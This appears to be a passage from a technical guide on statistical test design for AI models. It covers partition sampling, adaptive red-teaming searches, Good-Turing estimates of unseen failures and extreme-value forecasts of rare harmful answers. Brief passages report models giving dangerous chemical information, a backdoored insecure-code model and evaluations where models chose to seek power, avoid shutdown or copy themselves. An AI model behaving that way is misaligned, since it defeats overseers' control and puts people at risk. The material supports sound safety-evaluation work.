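The expression in square brackets is the weighted geometric mean of the groups' success rates. A geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean, which here is 1 − p. The chance of a miss is therefore at most (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance under random testing, and it is lower unless all groups have the same failure rate.

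In 2000 Chen and Yu proved that no other allocation has this guarantee. Any other allocation gives some group less than its proportional share. If all the failures are in that group and are rare even there, the tester will run fewer trials in it than random testing would on average, and will be less likely to catch a failure.

The benefit of proportional sampling depends on how well the groups separate good conditions from bad. The three models from the last section all have an overall failure rate of 0.2 percent, and random testing with 1,000 trials has an 86 percent chance of catching a failure in each. Proportional sampling can raise that chance if the bad conditions form their own group, even if the tester doesn't know which group it is. For the model that fails 20 percent of the time in 1 percent of conditions, the bad group gets ten trials and the chance rises to 89 percent. For the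 model that always fails in 0.2 percent of conditions, the bad group gets two trials and the failure is certain to appear. For the model that fails equally often everywhere, the chance stays at 86 percent.

Exact proportions are often impossible. If a group makes up one in 10,000 conditions, its share of 1,000 tests is a tenth of a test. The tester has to leave it out or give it more than its share, and either way the guarantee no longer strictly holds. Chen and colleagues recommend giving each group one test, then adding tests one at a time to whichever group has the lowest ratio of tests to size. In simulations, about 99 percent of the allocations that were as close to proportional as whole numbers allowed did better on average than random testing. They also cite an experiment on published programs with deliberately inserted errors, in which the testers divided the inputs into equal groups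 and ran one test in each. The improvement over random testing averaged about 7.5 percent and ranged from insignificant to 27 percent.

Ntafos objected in 1998 that proportional sampling makes the stronger method behave like the weaker one, and that the gain is too small to justify the effort. Chen and colleagues replied that they had only called it the safe method when the tester knows nothing about where the failures are, not the best one. They consider it unsuitable for a tester who would rather take more risk for better results.

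Most of this work compares the methods using fixed failure rates. In *Partition testing vs. random testing*, Gutjahr (1999) argued that this systematically favours random testing, since testers don't know the failure rates and should treat them as random. He showed that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to catch a failure, and can be up to k times as likely with k groups, if the groups' failure rates are independent and have the same expected value.

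An extreme example shows how that factor can arise. Suppose one group contains nearly all conditions, nine others contain very few, and each of the ten has a 1 percent chance of always failing. Ten random trials would almost all fall in the large group, so they would act like repeats of a single condition and catch a failure about 1 percent of the time. One trial in each group would catch a failure 9.6 percent of the time.

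The proofs by Chen and Yu and by Gutjahr are compatible because Chen and Yu asked which allocation is never worse than random testing, however the failures are arranged, while Gutjahr averaged over the arrangements that a tester considers possible. His result depends on the tester expecting the same failure rate in small groups as in large ones. Also, most of the advantage in the example comes from catching failures in groups that users hardly ever encounter.

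*PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) applies proportional sampling to metamorphic testing, a method for programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester checks a relation that should hold between several outputs. For example, a sine program should give the same result for 10 degrees and 370 degrees. Zhou and colleagues proved that choosing either the starting inputs or the sets of related inputs in proportion to group size is never worse than choosing them at random. They report that experiments on eight programs with 184 artificial faults agreed with the theory. The programs were ordinary software, such as a mortgage calculator, but engineers have also used metamorphic testing on language models.

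### Acting on a suspicion

A tester who suspects a particular condition can give it more than its proportional share of trials and still use most of the budget to look elsewhere. Suppose the model fails 20 percent of the time in 1 percent of conditions, and the tester's suspicion that a particular condition is one of these is right with probability q. The tester can spread all 1,000 trials at random, or run 100 in the suspected condition and spread the other 900 at random.

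Spreading all 1,000 trials misses the failure with probability 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5 percent. If the tester splits the budget and the suspicion is wrong, the chance of a miss is 0.998⁹⁰⁰, or 16.5 percent. If the suspicion is right, 100 trials at a failure rate of 20 percent are practically certain to expose the failure. The chance of a miss with the split budget is therefore (1 − q) × 0.998⁹⁰⁰, and splitting is better when

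(1 − q) × 0.998⁹⁰⁰ < 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰

Dividing both sides by 0.998⁹⁰⁰ gives 1 − q < 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 0.819, so q must be more than about 18 percent. This is also the chance that the 100 trials would have caught a failure if the tester had spread them at random. The threshold is well below one half because a wrong suspicion lowers the chance of catching a failure by only 3 percentage points, while a right one raises it by 13.5.

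A smaller bet requires less confidence. If the tester spends m trials on a condition that would fail at rate r, the general threshold is

q > [1 − (1 − p)ᵐ] / [1 − (1 − r)ᵐ]

With p at 0.2 percent and r at 20 percent, it gives the following values:

| Trials spent on the suspect condition | Suspicion must be right with a probability above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 4.0% |
| 50 | 9.5% |
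| 100 | 18.1% |

A condition picked at random has a 1 percent chance of being bad, so any condition more likely than that to be bad is worth one trial. Twenty trials are almost certain to expose a 20 percent failure rate, so a tester with 100 trials to spare would do better to test five about equally plausible suspects than one. Longer runs make sense for a suspect that might fail only occasionally, but the suspicion then has to be stronger. To justify 100 trials, the chance that the condition is bad must be at least 21 percent if it would fail 2 percent of the time, and at least 46 percent if it would fail 0.5 percent of the time.

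Suspicions about which conditions are bad are most valuable when failures are very rare. If one condition in 10,000 is bad, and bad conditions fail 20 percent of the time, 1,000 random trials have only a 2 percent chance of producing a failure. Using 100 of them to test a suspect condition is then worthwhile if the suspicion has more than a 0.2 percent chance of being right.

The weak point of this calculation is q, which the tester has to guess. Frankl and colleagues warn against trusting testers' own judgement of how well they predict failures. They suggest that a large organisation should measure this by comparing the results of targeted tests with those of tests drawn from typical use. An AI developer could similarly record how often the conditions that its staff suspected turned out to be bad.

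### Separate claims for separate groups

The number of trials also depends on whether the tester wants a claim about all conditions together or about each group. By the formula for clean results, 2,995 independent trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the overall failure rate is below 0.1 percent. If the tester divides these trials equally among 20 groups of equal size, each group gets about 150 trials, which on their own show only that its failure rate is below about 2 percent. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent for each group, the tester needs 2,995 clean trials per group, or 59,900 in total.

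Even then, the 95 percent confidence applies to each group separately. With 20 such claims, the chance that at least one is wrong can be much higher than 5 percent. A tester who wants to be 95 percent confident that all 20 limits hold at once needs about 5,990 clean trials in each group, or nearly 120,000 altogether.

Hamlet and Taylor say that partition testing should be "divide and conquer" but can turn into "divide and founder". One problem becomes many, and each is harder than the original because assuring the whole to a given level requires assuring every part to a higher level. They derived this from a model of hidden defects that they considered more questionable than their analysis of failure rates, but the trial counts above don't depend on that model.

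A developer who promises that the model is safe in every group needs the extra trials to set a separate limit for each one, but a developer who promises only a low overall failure rate can skip them. An overall rate of 0.1 percent is compatible with the model failing 2 percent of the time in one of the 20 groups and never in the rest. If the groups are languages, speakers of that one language would experience failures 20 times as often as the overall rate suggests.

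The pooled claim is valid for a partitioned test if the allocation is proportional. Chen and colleagues show that such a test is no more likely than a random test to miss every failure, so the usual limit still covers the overall failure rate. Without proportional allocation, the limit can be too low. Suppose a tester runs 500 trials in a group with 90 percent of the conditions and 500 in a group with the other 10 percent, and all 1,000 are clean. The rule of three does not justify a limit of 0.3 percent here, because the failures might all be in the large group, which had only 500 trials. The limit for that group is 0.6 percent, so the overall limit is about 0.54 percent.

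### Recovering the overall failure rate

A tester who has sampled some groups more heavily than others can't estimate the overall failure rate by dividing all failures by all trials. Instead, the tester calculates the failure rate in each group and weights it by the group's share of conditions. If fᵢ is the number of failures in group i, the estimate is

w₁(f₁/n₁) + w₂(f₂/n₂) + … + wₖ(fₖ/nₖ)

For example, suppose a model fails 20 percent of the time in a group that makes up 1 percent of the conditions, and never fails elsewhere. The tester runs 500 trials in this group and 500 in the rest, and sees about 100 failures. The raw failure rate is 10 percent, which is 50 times the true rate of 0.2 percent. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of the conditions gives 0.01 × 100/500 + 0.99 × 0/500, or 0.2 percent.

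The variance of the weighted estimate is

w₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + … + wₖ²pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ

In this example, uneven sampling reduces the standard error of the estimate from 0.14 percentage points with 1,000 random trials to about 0.02, because the tester took so many trials from the only group that fails.

If the failures are elsewhere, uneven sampling makes the estimate worse. Suppose one group has 81 percent of the conditions, 19 others have 1 percent each, and the failure rate is the same in all of them. If a tester runs 50 trials in every group, the estimate has about 13 times the variance it would have with proportional sampling, so the 1,000 trials are only as precise as 76 proportional ones. Most of the uncertainty comes from the large group, where a single failure adds 1.6 percentage points to the estimate, compared with 0.02 in a small group.

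Survey statisticians find the best compromise by making nᵢ proportional to wᵢ√[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]. When failures are rare, a group that fails 100 times as often as the others should get about ten times as many trials for its size. The tester has to guess the failure rates or estimate them from a small pilot test. The rule also treats all failures as equally serious. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos for failures with different costs. A tester who expects no failures and wants the tightest limit on their total cost should make the number of tests in each group proportional to the group's share of use multiplied by the cost of a failure there.

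All of these estimates depend on knowing how common each group is. If the group in the earlier example makes up 3 percent of conditions instead of 1 percent, the true overall failure rate is 0.6 percent, three times the estimate of 0.2 percent, and more trials would not correct the error.

### Reliability after the failures are fixed

Frankl and colleagues use the name delivered reliability for their preferred measure of a testing method, which is how reliable the program is after the fixes. Suppose that a program has several faults. Fault i causes a failure in use with probability qᵢ, and a test exposes it with probability dᵢ. If the developers fix every fault that T tests expose, the expected failure rate after the fixes is

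q₁(1 − d₁)ᵀ + q₂(1 − d₂)ᵀ + …

Faults that users rarely trigger add little to this sum, so a method can keep producing failures and fixes while hardly improving the program. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

In one example, a program has a large fault that causes a failure in 1 percent of uses and five small faults that each cause a failure in 0.1 percent. The total failure rate is 1.5 percent. To reduce it to 1 percent or less, the developers must find either the large fault or all five small ones. They have six tests. Each fault is in its own group of inputs, and a partition tester runs one test per group. The tester has good intuition about the small faults and has a 50 percent chance of exposing each, but only a 1 percent chance of exposing the large one.

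| | Six tests drawn from typical use | One test in each of six groups |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching at least one failure | 8.7% | 96.9% |
| Chance of reaching the 1% target | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| Expected failure rate after fixes | 1.44% | 1.24% |

The partition tester is 11 times as likely to catch a failure but less likely to reach the target, because only one of the six tests can expose the large fault. Partition testing still gives a lower expected failure rate, so the better method depends on whether the developers care about the average result or about meeting the target.

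The better method can also change with the number of tests. Frankl and colleagues describe a program with one large fault, which partition testing exposes easily, and 19 small ones, which it almost never exposes. After 400 tests, random testing from typical use has a 69 percent chance of having caught a failure, compared with 64 percent for partition testing. But partition testing leaves a lower expected failure rate, 0.226 percent compared with 0.250 percent. The expected rates are equal after about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, random testing has reduced the rate to 0.07 percent, while partition testing leaves it at 0.19 percent because the small faults remain.

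These calculations weigh a fault only by how often it causes failures, so they would undervalue a method that finds rare but catastrophic failures. Frankl and colleagues note that one could repeat the analysis separately for each level of severity. They also assume that every fix removes the fault completely and introduces no new ones. This is harder to assume for a language model, because developers often fix a failure by training the model further. For example, a developer who tested the insecure-code model of Dubiński and colleagues only with ordinary questions would have wrongly concluded that mixing harmless chat into its training data had removed the fault.

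## Searching for failures and keeping the finds varied

In an adaptive search, testers choose each new test based on earlier results, instead of deciding in advance how to divide their budget of trials among known groups. They run a first batch of tests, score how close each one came to a failure, generate new tests similar to the ones that came closest, and repeat until the budget runs out. In automated red-teaming, one language model can write the new tests while another grades the answers.

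### How a search closes in on failures

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, describe a tool called STELLAR that runs such a search. It stores each test as a list of features. For a car's navigation assistant, these might be a restaurant, Italian food and a rating of 4. The search has four steps:

1. The software draws 20 combinations of features at random, and a language model turns each one into a request that a driver might make.
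2. The assistant answers the requests, and the software scores the answers, partly with a second language model as judge.
3. The software picks pairs of tests, favouring those with the worst scores, and swaps features between them. A request for an Italian restaurant rated 4 and one for a German bar rated 5 can produce a request for an Italian bar rated 5. It also changes some features at random.
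4. The assistant answers the new requests, the software keeps the most promising tests, and the search returns to step 3.

This loop tends to collect many failures of one kind. Suppose a model fails in 1 percent of conditions, the failures are split equally among ten kinds, and a small change to a failing condition produces another failure of the same kind half the time. A tester who draws 1,000 conditions at random will see about 10 failures of about six kinds. If the tester instead stops drawing at random after the first failure, which takes about 100 tests to find, and spends the other 900 on variations of it, they will see about 450 failures, all of one kind.

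The tester could also try 20 variations of each failure and then go back to drawing at random. With 1,000 tests, this gives about 90 failures of five or six kinds. It finds nearly as many kinds as random testing because more than 800 of the tests are still random draws.

Sorokin and colleagues built two versions of STELLAR that make a similar compromise. Both keep an archive of failures and favour new tests that are far from everything in it. They measure distance with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. In each round, they also replace some of the least promising tests with new ones. STELLAR-D draws the replacements at random, while STELLAR-DS draws several candidates for each replacement and takes the one farthest from the archive.

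### The measured trade-off

The experiment covered five systems: language models answering unsafe requests, two navigation assistants, and two assistants that control functions such as windows and heating. BMW supplied one assistant of each type, and the others were open-source. Running the systems with different language models gave 18 configurations. Each method had two hours per run, enough for about 900 tests, and the failure counts are averages over six runs.

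To compare the variety of the failures, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all methods and grouped similar ones into clusters. Coverage is the share of clusters that a method's failures reach. The table averages the results over the models in each system, with STELLAR-DS as the diversified search:

| System | Failures: plain search | Failures: diversified | Failures: random | Coverage: plain search | Coverage: diversified | Coverage: random |
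|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 207 | 120 | 77 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Car controls, open-source | 90 | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |

In these four systems, diversified search found between a quarter and almost half fewer failures than plain search, but its coverage was 3 to 11 percentage points higher. In the fifth, BMW's car-control assistant, diversified search was hardly better than random testing. It found 147 failures, compared with 144 for random testing, and both reached 96 percent coverage. Across all five systems, coverage averaged 78 percent for both diversified search and random testing, and 72 percent for plain search.

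The paper's claim that plain and diversified search did not differ significantly on unsafe requests is hard to accept given its own figures. For GPT-4o, plain search found 216 ± 17 failures per run, while the diversified search, STELLAR-DS, found 114 ± 14.

The published coverage figures measure how varied a small random sample of each method's failures is, not how many kinds of failure the method found in total. Since a method with more failures would tend to reach more clusters, Sorokin and colleagues measured coverage on equal-sized random samples of each method's failures. Suppose a search finds 160 failures of one kind and one each of 40 other kinds, while random testing finds 20 failures, all of different kinds. A sample of 20 from the search would contain about five kinds, so the search would look much worse, although it found 41 kinds and random testing only 20. The variety of a small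 sample matters to a developer who reads only a few reports, but one who can sort through them all would want the total number of kinds.

The judge also made mistakes. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed failures and is 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.79 for unsafe requests, 0.71 for navigation and 0.96 for car controls. A search guided by the judge's scores also favours requests that the judge gets wrong, so some of the extra failures may be false alarms.

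### Varied replies from a simulated user

Evaluators usually test agents that hold long conversations by running the same task several times from the beginning. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) introduced an alternative called DIVERT in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*. They used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, in which one language model plays the customer and another is the agent under test.

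DIVERT saves the complete state of the conversation before each customer message. A language model then picks the message that, if changed, would most affect the agent's behaviour. It writes three alternatives that keep the customer's aim, and the software continues the conversation from the one least similar to the original. In one example, the agent refused to cancel a booking because it had no proof of insurance. In the new branch, the customer gave a confirmation number, and the agent cancelled the booking although its records showed no insurance.

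Nakash and colleagues compared several ways of using 12 conversations per task, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the agent. The results are averages over the three domains, and tokens are the pieces of text that a model generates:

| How the 12 conversations were run | Tasks with at least one failure | Failures per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 from the beginning | 78 | 13.6 |
| 8 from the beginning, 4 continued from a chosen point with an ordinary reply | 75 | 15.1 |
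| The same, with replies written to challenge the agent | 80 | 15.8 |
| The same, with the least similar of three such replies | 81 | 16.2 |

Continuing from the middle without varying the reply took less computation to find each failure but exposed failures in fewer tasks. This fits the earlier arithmetic on repeats, since conversations with the same beginning are more alike than conversations that start afresh, and so each extra one adds less. Varying the reply more than made up for the loss, but the gain over ordinary repetition was only three tasks out of 78. In the airline tasks, about a quarter of the simulated customers' messages strayed from the customer's stated aim, with or without DIVERT, so the simulated customer may have caused some of the failures.

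Diversity lowered the number of failures in STELLAR but raised the number of failing tasks in DIVERT, partly because the two studies measure success differently. STELLAR counts every failing request, even if it closely resembles the last one, while DIVERT counts each failing task only once, however many times it fails.

Varied tests also replaced different kinds of tests in the two studies. In STELLAR, they replaced tests near known failures, where another failure was likely. In DIVERT, they replaced repeats of the same task, and the software took conversations in turn without favouring those that had failed. Varied replies could therefore also raise the number of failures per token, a measure that counts every failure. STELLAR's diversified search likewise found more failures than random testing in most configurations, but usually fewer than the plain search, which concentrated on known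 failures.

### The dispute over evenly spread tests

Software engineers had already debated whether to spread tests out before any failure appears. Their method for doing this, adaptive random testing, dates from 2001. The tester draws several candidate inputs at random and runs the one whose nearest already tested input is farthest away. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* that inputs that make a program fail tend to lie close together, so an input near several successes will probably succeed too.

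How much it helps to spread tests evenly depends on the shape of the failure region. If a program fails whenever two numbers are both between 0 and 10, the failing inputs form a block, which evenly spread tests are good at hitting. If it fails only when both numbers are multiples of 4, the failing inputs are scattered among successes, and a test's distance from earlier tests does little to predict whether it will fail. Blocks and strips seem to be more common than scattered points. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) reports that in experiments on 12 numerical programs with inserted errors, adaptive random testing reached the first failure with up to 50 percent fewer tests than random testing.

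Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, objected that such results came from simulations or from programs with unreasonably high failure rates. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with artificial errors. Once they included the time spent measuring distances, adaptive random testing was highly inefficient even on trivial problems. In a small program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within milliseconds, while the adaptive method took prohibitively long. Even when they ignored computing time and used a small, fixed number of tests, the adaptive method was only slightly more likely than random testing to catch a failure.

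The two complaints are connected, because the number of distances grows with the square of the number of tests. Suppose the tester compares ten candidates for each test and the method halves the number of tests needed. For a failure rate of 1 in 100, the tester runs 50 tests instead of 100 and calculates about 12,500 distances, or 250 for each test saved. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester runs 5,000 tests instead of 10,000 and calculates about 125 million distances, or 25,000 for each test saved. If each distance takes a microsecond to calculate, saving a test at the lower failure rate takes 0.025 seconds, which is very little for a language model that takes several seconds to answer but far too much for a program that runs in a microsecond.

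In *Testing insights*, Meyer (2011) rejected Arcuri and Briand's evidence because it came from artificial faults. His own group tested real software, and he wrote that he would not believe any insight from studies of inserted faults. But the same objection applies to the first favorable evidence for adaptive random testing, which came from 12 programs.

The time spent calculating distances between tests matters much less with language models, because the software can do the calculations while it waits for the model's answers, as Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) note in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*. They tried the method on 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with gaps for the user's input, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They scored each ordering of the tests from 0 to 100 by how early the failures came, with a random ordering scoring about 50. Their best measure of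 distance raised this score by 7.24 percent on average and by up to 34.3 percent.

The gain varied greatly between tasks. With that measure, which judges how similar two texts are by compressing them together, the score was 82.6 on a task about following directions, compared with 48.3 for a random order. On a logic puzzle with three objects, it was only 35.6, compared with 49.9 for a random order. Measuring distance by the meaning of sentences gave no advantage on the directions task. Testers therefore need to know which differences between inputs matter for the failure, but they often will not know this. Each pool held at most 1,000 inputs, so the experiment does not answer Arcuri and Briand's question about rare failures.

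Yoon and colleagues also defend finding similar failures. In ordinary software, neighbouring failures usually share a cause, so one example is enough to locate it. A prompt has no faulty line of code, and a developer may need to see a pattern of wrong answers before knowing how to change the instructions. Their method can therefore measure distance from passed tests alone, which lets it search again near a failure.

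### Counting kinds of failure

Testers who want variety have to decide when two failures are of the same kind. Sorokin and colleagues use software to group similar requests and answers, while Nakash and colleagues treat each task as a separate kind. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest that a failure could count as new if the developer's existing fixes would not deal with it. This ties the count to a practical decision, but what counts as new changes as developers add fixes.

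The number of kinds of failure depends heavily on how finely the tester divides them. Li and colleagues examined 5,001 coding-agent sessions, of which 1,033 had scores low enough to suggest a failure. A language model described each failure, and software sorted the descriptions into 538 kinds, about one for every two suspect sessions. A coarser classification would make the same failures look much less varied.

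Coverage also doesn't measure how evenly the failures are spread across kinds. If 100 failures fall into four kinds, coverage is complete whether the split is 25 each or 97, 1, 1 and 1. Normalised entropy is 100 percent for the even split and about 12 percent for the uneven one. STELLAR's plain search averaged 85 percent normalised entropy, and both its DS version and random testing averaged 89 percent.

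Tests that cover many kinds of input can still find few kinds of failure. One method in the STELLAR study chose tests to cover combinations of values for every set of four features. On the open-source car-control assistant, it found more than twice as many failures as random testing (57 compared with 25), but those failures covered only 28 percent of the clusters, compared with 54 percent for random testing.

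Coverage of a model's internal activity can also mislead. Researchers who study small neural networks measure it by counting the neurons that a set of tests activates. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that this method is poorly suited to language models, because any change of meaning activates different neurons, whether or not it matters for safety. By their criteria, rewording a prompt or adding harmless prompts should not raise the coverage of a safety test. They measure activity only along directions that they associate with harmful requests, which requires access to the model's internals.

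### The chance that the next test shows something new

Ecologists face a similar problem when they catch insects in a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the species that they have seen exactly once. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n tests, the chance that the next test shows a new kind is approximately

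f₁/n

To see why, suppose we set aside one of the n tests at random. Its result is of a kind not seen in the other tests exactly when that kind appears once in the whole set, which is true for f₁ of the n tests. If kind i appears with probability qᵢ per test, the expected value of f₁/n is the sum of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds. This is the chance that the nth test shows a new kind, and it exceeds the chance for the next test by at most 1/n.

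Suppose a tester draws 1,000 conversations at random from typical use and finds 40 failures. One kind of failure appears 20 times, three others appear 9, 3 and 2 times, and six more appear once each. The estimated chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is 6/1,000, or 0.6 percent. The overall failure rate is about 4 percent, so roughly one in seven future failures would be of a kind the tester has not seen.

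Estimating how many kinds remain is much harder. A common formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen kinds as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. In the example this is 36/2, or 18. If one of the six single failures had appeared a second time, the estimate would have been 25/4, or about 6.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these formulas to fuzzing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs. It treated each path through the program's code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing program, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance of a new path was about 7 in a million per input. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million. The Chao1 estimate of the total number of paths implied that 77.6 percent had been found after 12 hours. By the end of the week that estimate had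 fallen, which implied that the 12-hour share was probably about 91 percent.

The fuzzer never crashed the program, but Böhme could still put an upper bound on the chance of a crash on a new path, because that chance cannot exceed the chance of finding a new path. The estimate is much less informative if the tester counts only kinds of failure. After a test with no failures, f₁ (the number of kinds seen exactly once) is zero, so the estimated chance of a new failure is also zero, whether the test had ten trials or 10,000. The rule of three is more useful in that case.

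*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a formula from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz to bound the estimate's error. With 1,000 independent draws, the estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the truth with 95 percent confidence. This bound holds for any distribution of kinds, so the actual error is often much smaller. Lowering the bound to half a point would take about a million draws.

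Testers who recalculate the estimate after every trial and stop as soon as it looks low enough tend to stop when it is too low by chance. Li and colleagues solve this with an upper limit that remains valid whenever the tester stops. In simulated tests on the coding sessions, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish with 95 percent confidence that the next one had less than a 10 percent chance of showing a new kind of failure. Using a cheaper, unreliable judge with occasional checks reduced the number of trusted labels needed to 896 but increased the number of sessions to 8,943.

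### No failure rate from a search

An adaptive search can make the estimate of new kinds of failure meaningless. If the tester in the example ran variations of the six single failures until each had appeared again, f₁ would fall to zero without any evidence about unseen kinds. Böhme found that his estimates became more accurate as fuzzing went on, even though his fuzzer was adaptive. But ten minutes into one run, he estimated that the share of the program's code exercised would rise from 70.5 to 71.7 percent in the next five minutes, and a sudden discovery raised it to 83.3 percent. His claims also apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

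The tester also cannot calculate the failure rate in real use from these results. GPT-4o produced 216 failures in two hours of plain search and 77 in two hours of random testing, but neither figure measures how often users would see a failure. Even the random tests drew from a list of features that the researchers had written, without regard to how often people make such requests. Importance sampling can correct for oversampling when the tester knows how much more likely each test was in the search than in real use, but a search that creates new tests from old ones does not normally provide those probabilities. The simplest remedy is to set aside part of the testing budget for a random sample of typical use and calculate the rate from that sample alone.

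## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

A random sample of typical use helps little if the failure is too rare to appear in it. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures. Researchers can use far fewer trials if they either measure how close each query comes to producing a failure and extrapolate from the riskiest queries, or sample from an altered distribution in which failures are common and then correct for the alteration.

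*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) took the first approach. It cites earlier work on rare failures in image classification and autonomous driving, and a 2024 paper by Wu and Hilton on how often random prompts make a language model choose a particular next token.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 requests for help with making a dangerous chemical. It may still have come much closer to complying with some requests than with others. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that an answer to it shows a given behaviour. If each query counts as a separate condition, this is the failure rate in that condition. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query. If the behaviour is producing one specific sentence, the tester can instead calculate the probability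 from the model's probabilities for each successive token.

They forecast three quantities for a deployment with n queries:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50 percent.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

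The forecasts use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For a wide class of distributions, the logarithm of this share falls in a nearly straight line at high scores:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

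where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that one query in n exceeds,

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast of the worst-query risk. Their reason for expecting a straight line is an analogy with the way a model's prediction error falls as its training grows, so the case for the method rests mainly on how well the forecasts turn out.

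The straight line has a simple consequence. If we write the highest elicitation probability as a power of ten, its exponent shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose two models both have an average elicitation probability of about 8 in a million. In the even model, every query has that probability. In the uneven model, one query in 100 exceeds 1 in 10,000 and one query in 1,000 exceeds 1 in 1,000. The exponent has gone from −4 to −3, so it shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase:

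| Number of queries | Worst query, even model | Worst query, uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0008% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.0008% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.0008% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.0008% | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 5% |

A tester who runs 1,000 queries once each will see no failures more than 99 percent of the time with either model. The chance of at least one failure in 100,000 queries is also the same for both, about 54 percent, because when each query is run only once, that chance depends only on the average failure rate. But a user who kept repeating the uneven model's worst query among those 100,000 would need about 50 attempts to get a failure, compared with about 130,000 for the even model.

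The forecast depends as much on the gap between the high scores as on their level. Suppose the score exceeded by one query in 100 fell to 1 in 100,000, while the score exceeded by one query in 1,000 stayed the same. The exponent would change from −5 to −3, and the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 2 to 8 percent, even though most of the riskier queries had become safer.

Running each query once is the best way to catch a failure, as advised earlier, but forecasting with this method requires many answers per query because a tester learns almost nothing about a query's elicitation probability from a single refusal. The repeats are unnecessary if the tester can calculate that probability directly.

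### The accuracy of the forecasts

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The models under test were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had developed them. The forecasts of worst-query risk started from 100 to 1,000 queries and extended to as many as 90,000, up to 900 times the starting number.

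For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation, instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error of each method in orders of magnitude:

| Quantity | Line through the top ten scores | Log-normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

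An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, yet 72 percent of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually fairly close but occasionally very wrong. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude in evaluations with 100 queries to 1.3 in those with 1,000. The line underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal distribution.

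Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a one-line recipe, which misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, forecasting from 1,000 queries this way would require at least 100,000 answers.

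They also varied the system prompt instead of the query. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in different fields and with different personalities, then answered multiple-choice questions that offered it a chance to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for forecasts from the log-normal distribution. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 and 18 points, when no system prompt in the evaluation had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

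### How the choice of queries affects a forecast

All these forecasts were for larger numbers of queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the kind of query changes, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. A line fitted to English questions about one chemical can be used to forecast the worst result among many more such questions, but it gives no information about questions in other languages or about an agent with access to a laboratory's ordering system.

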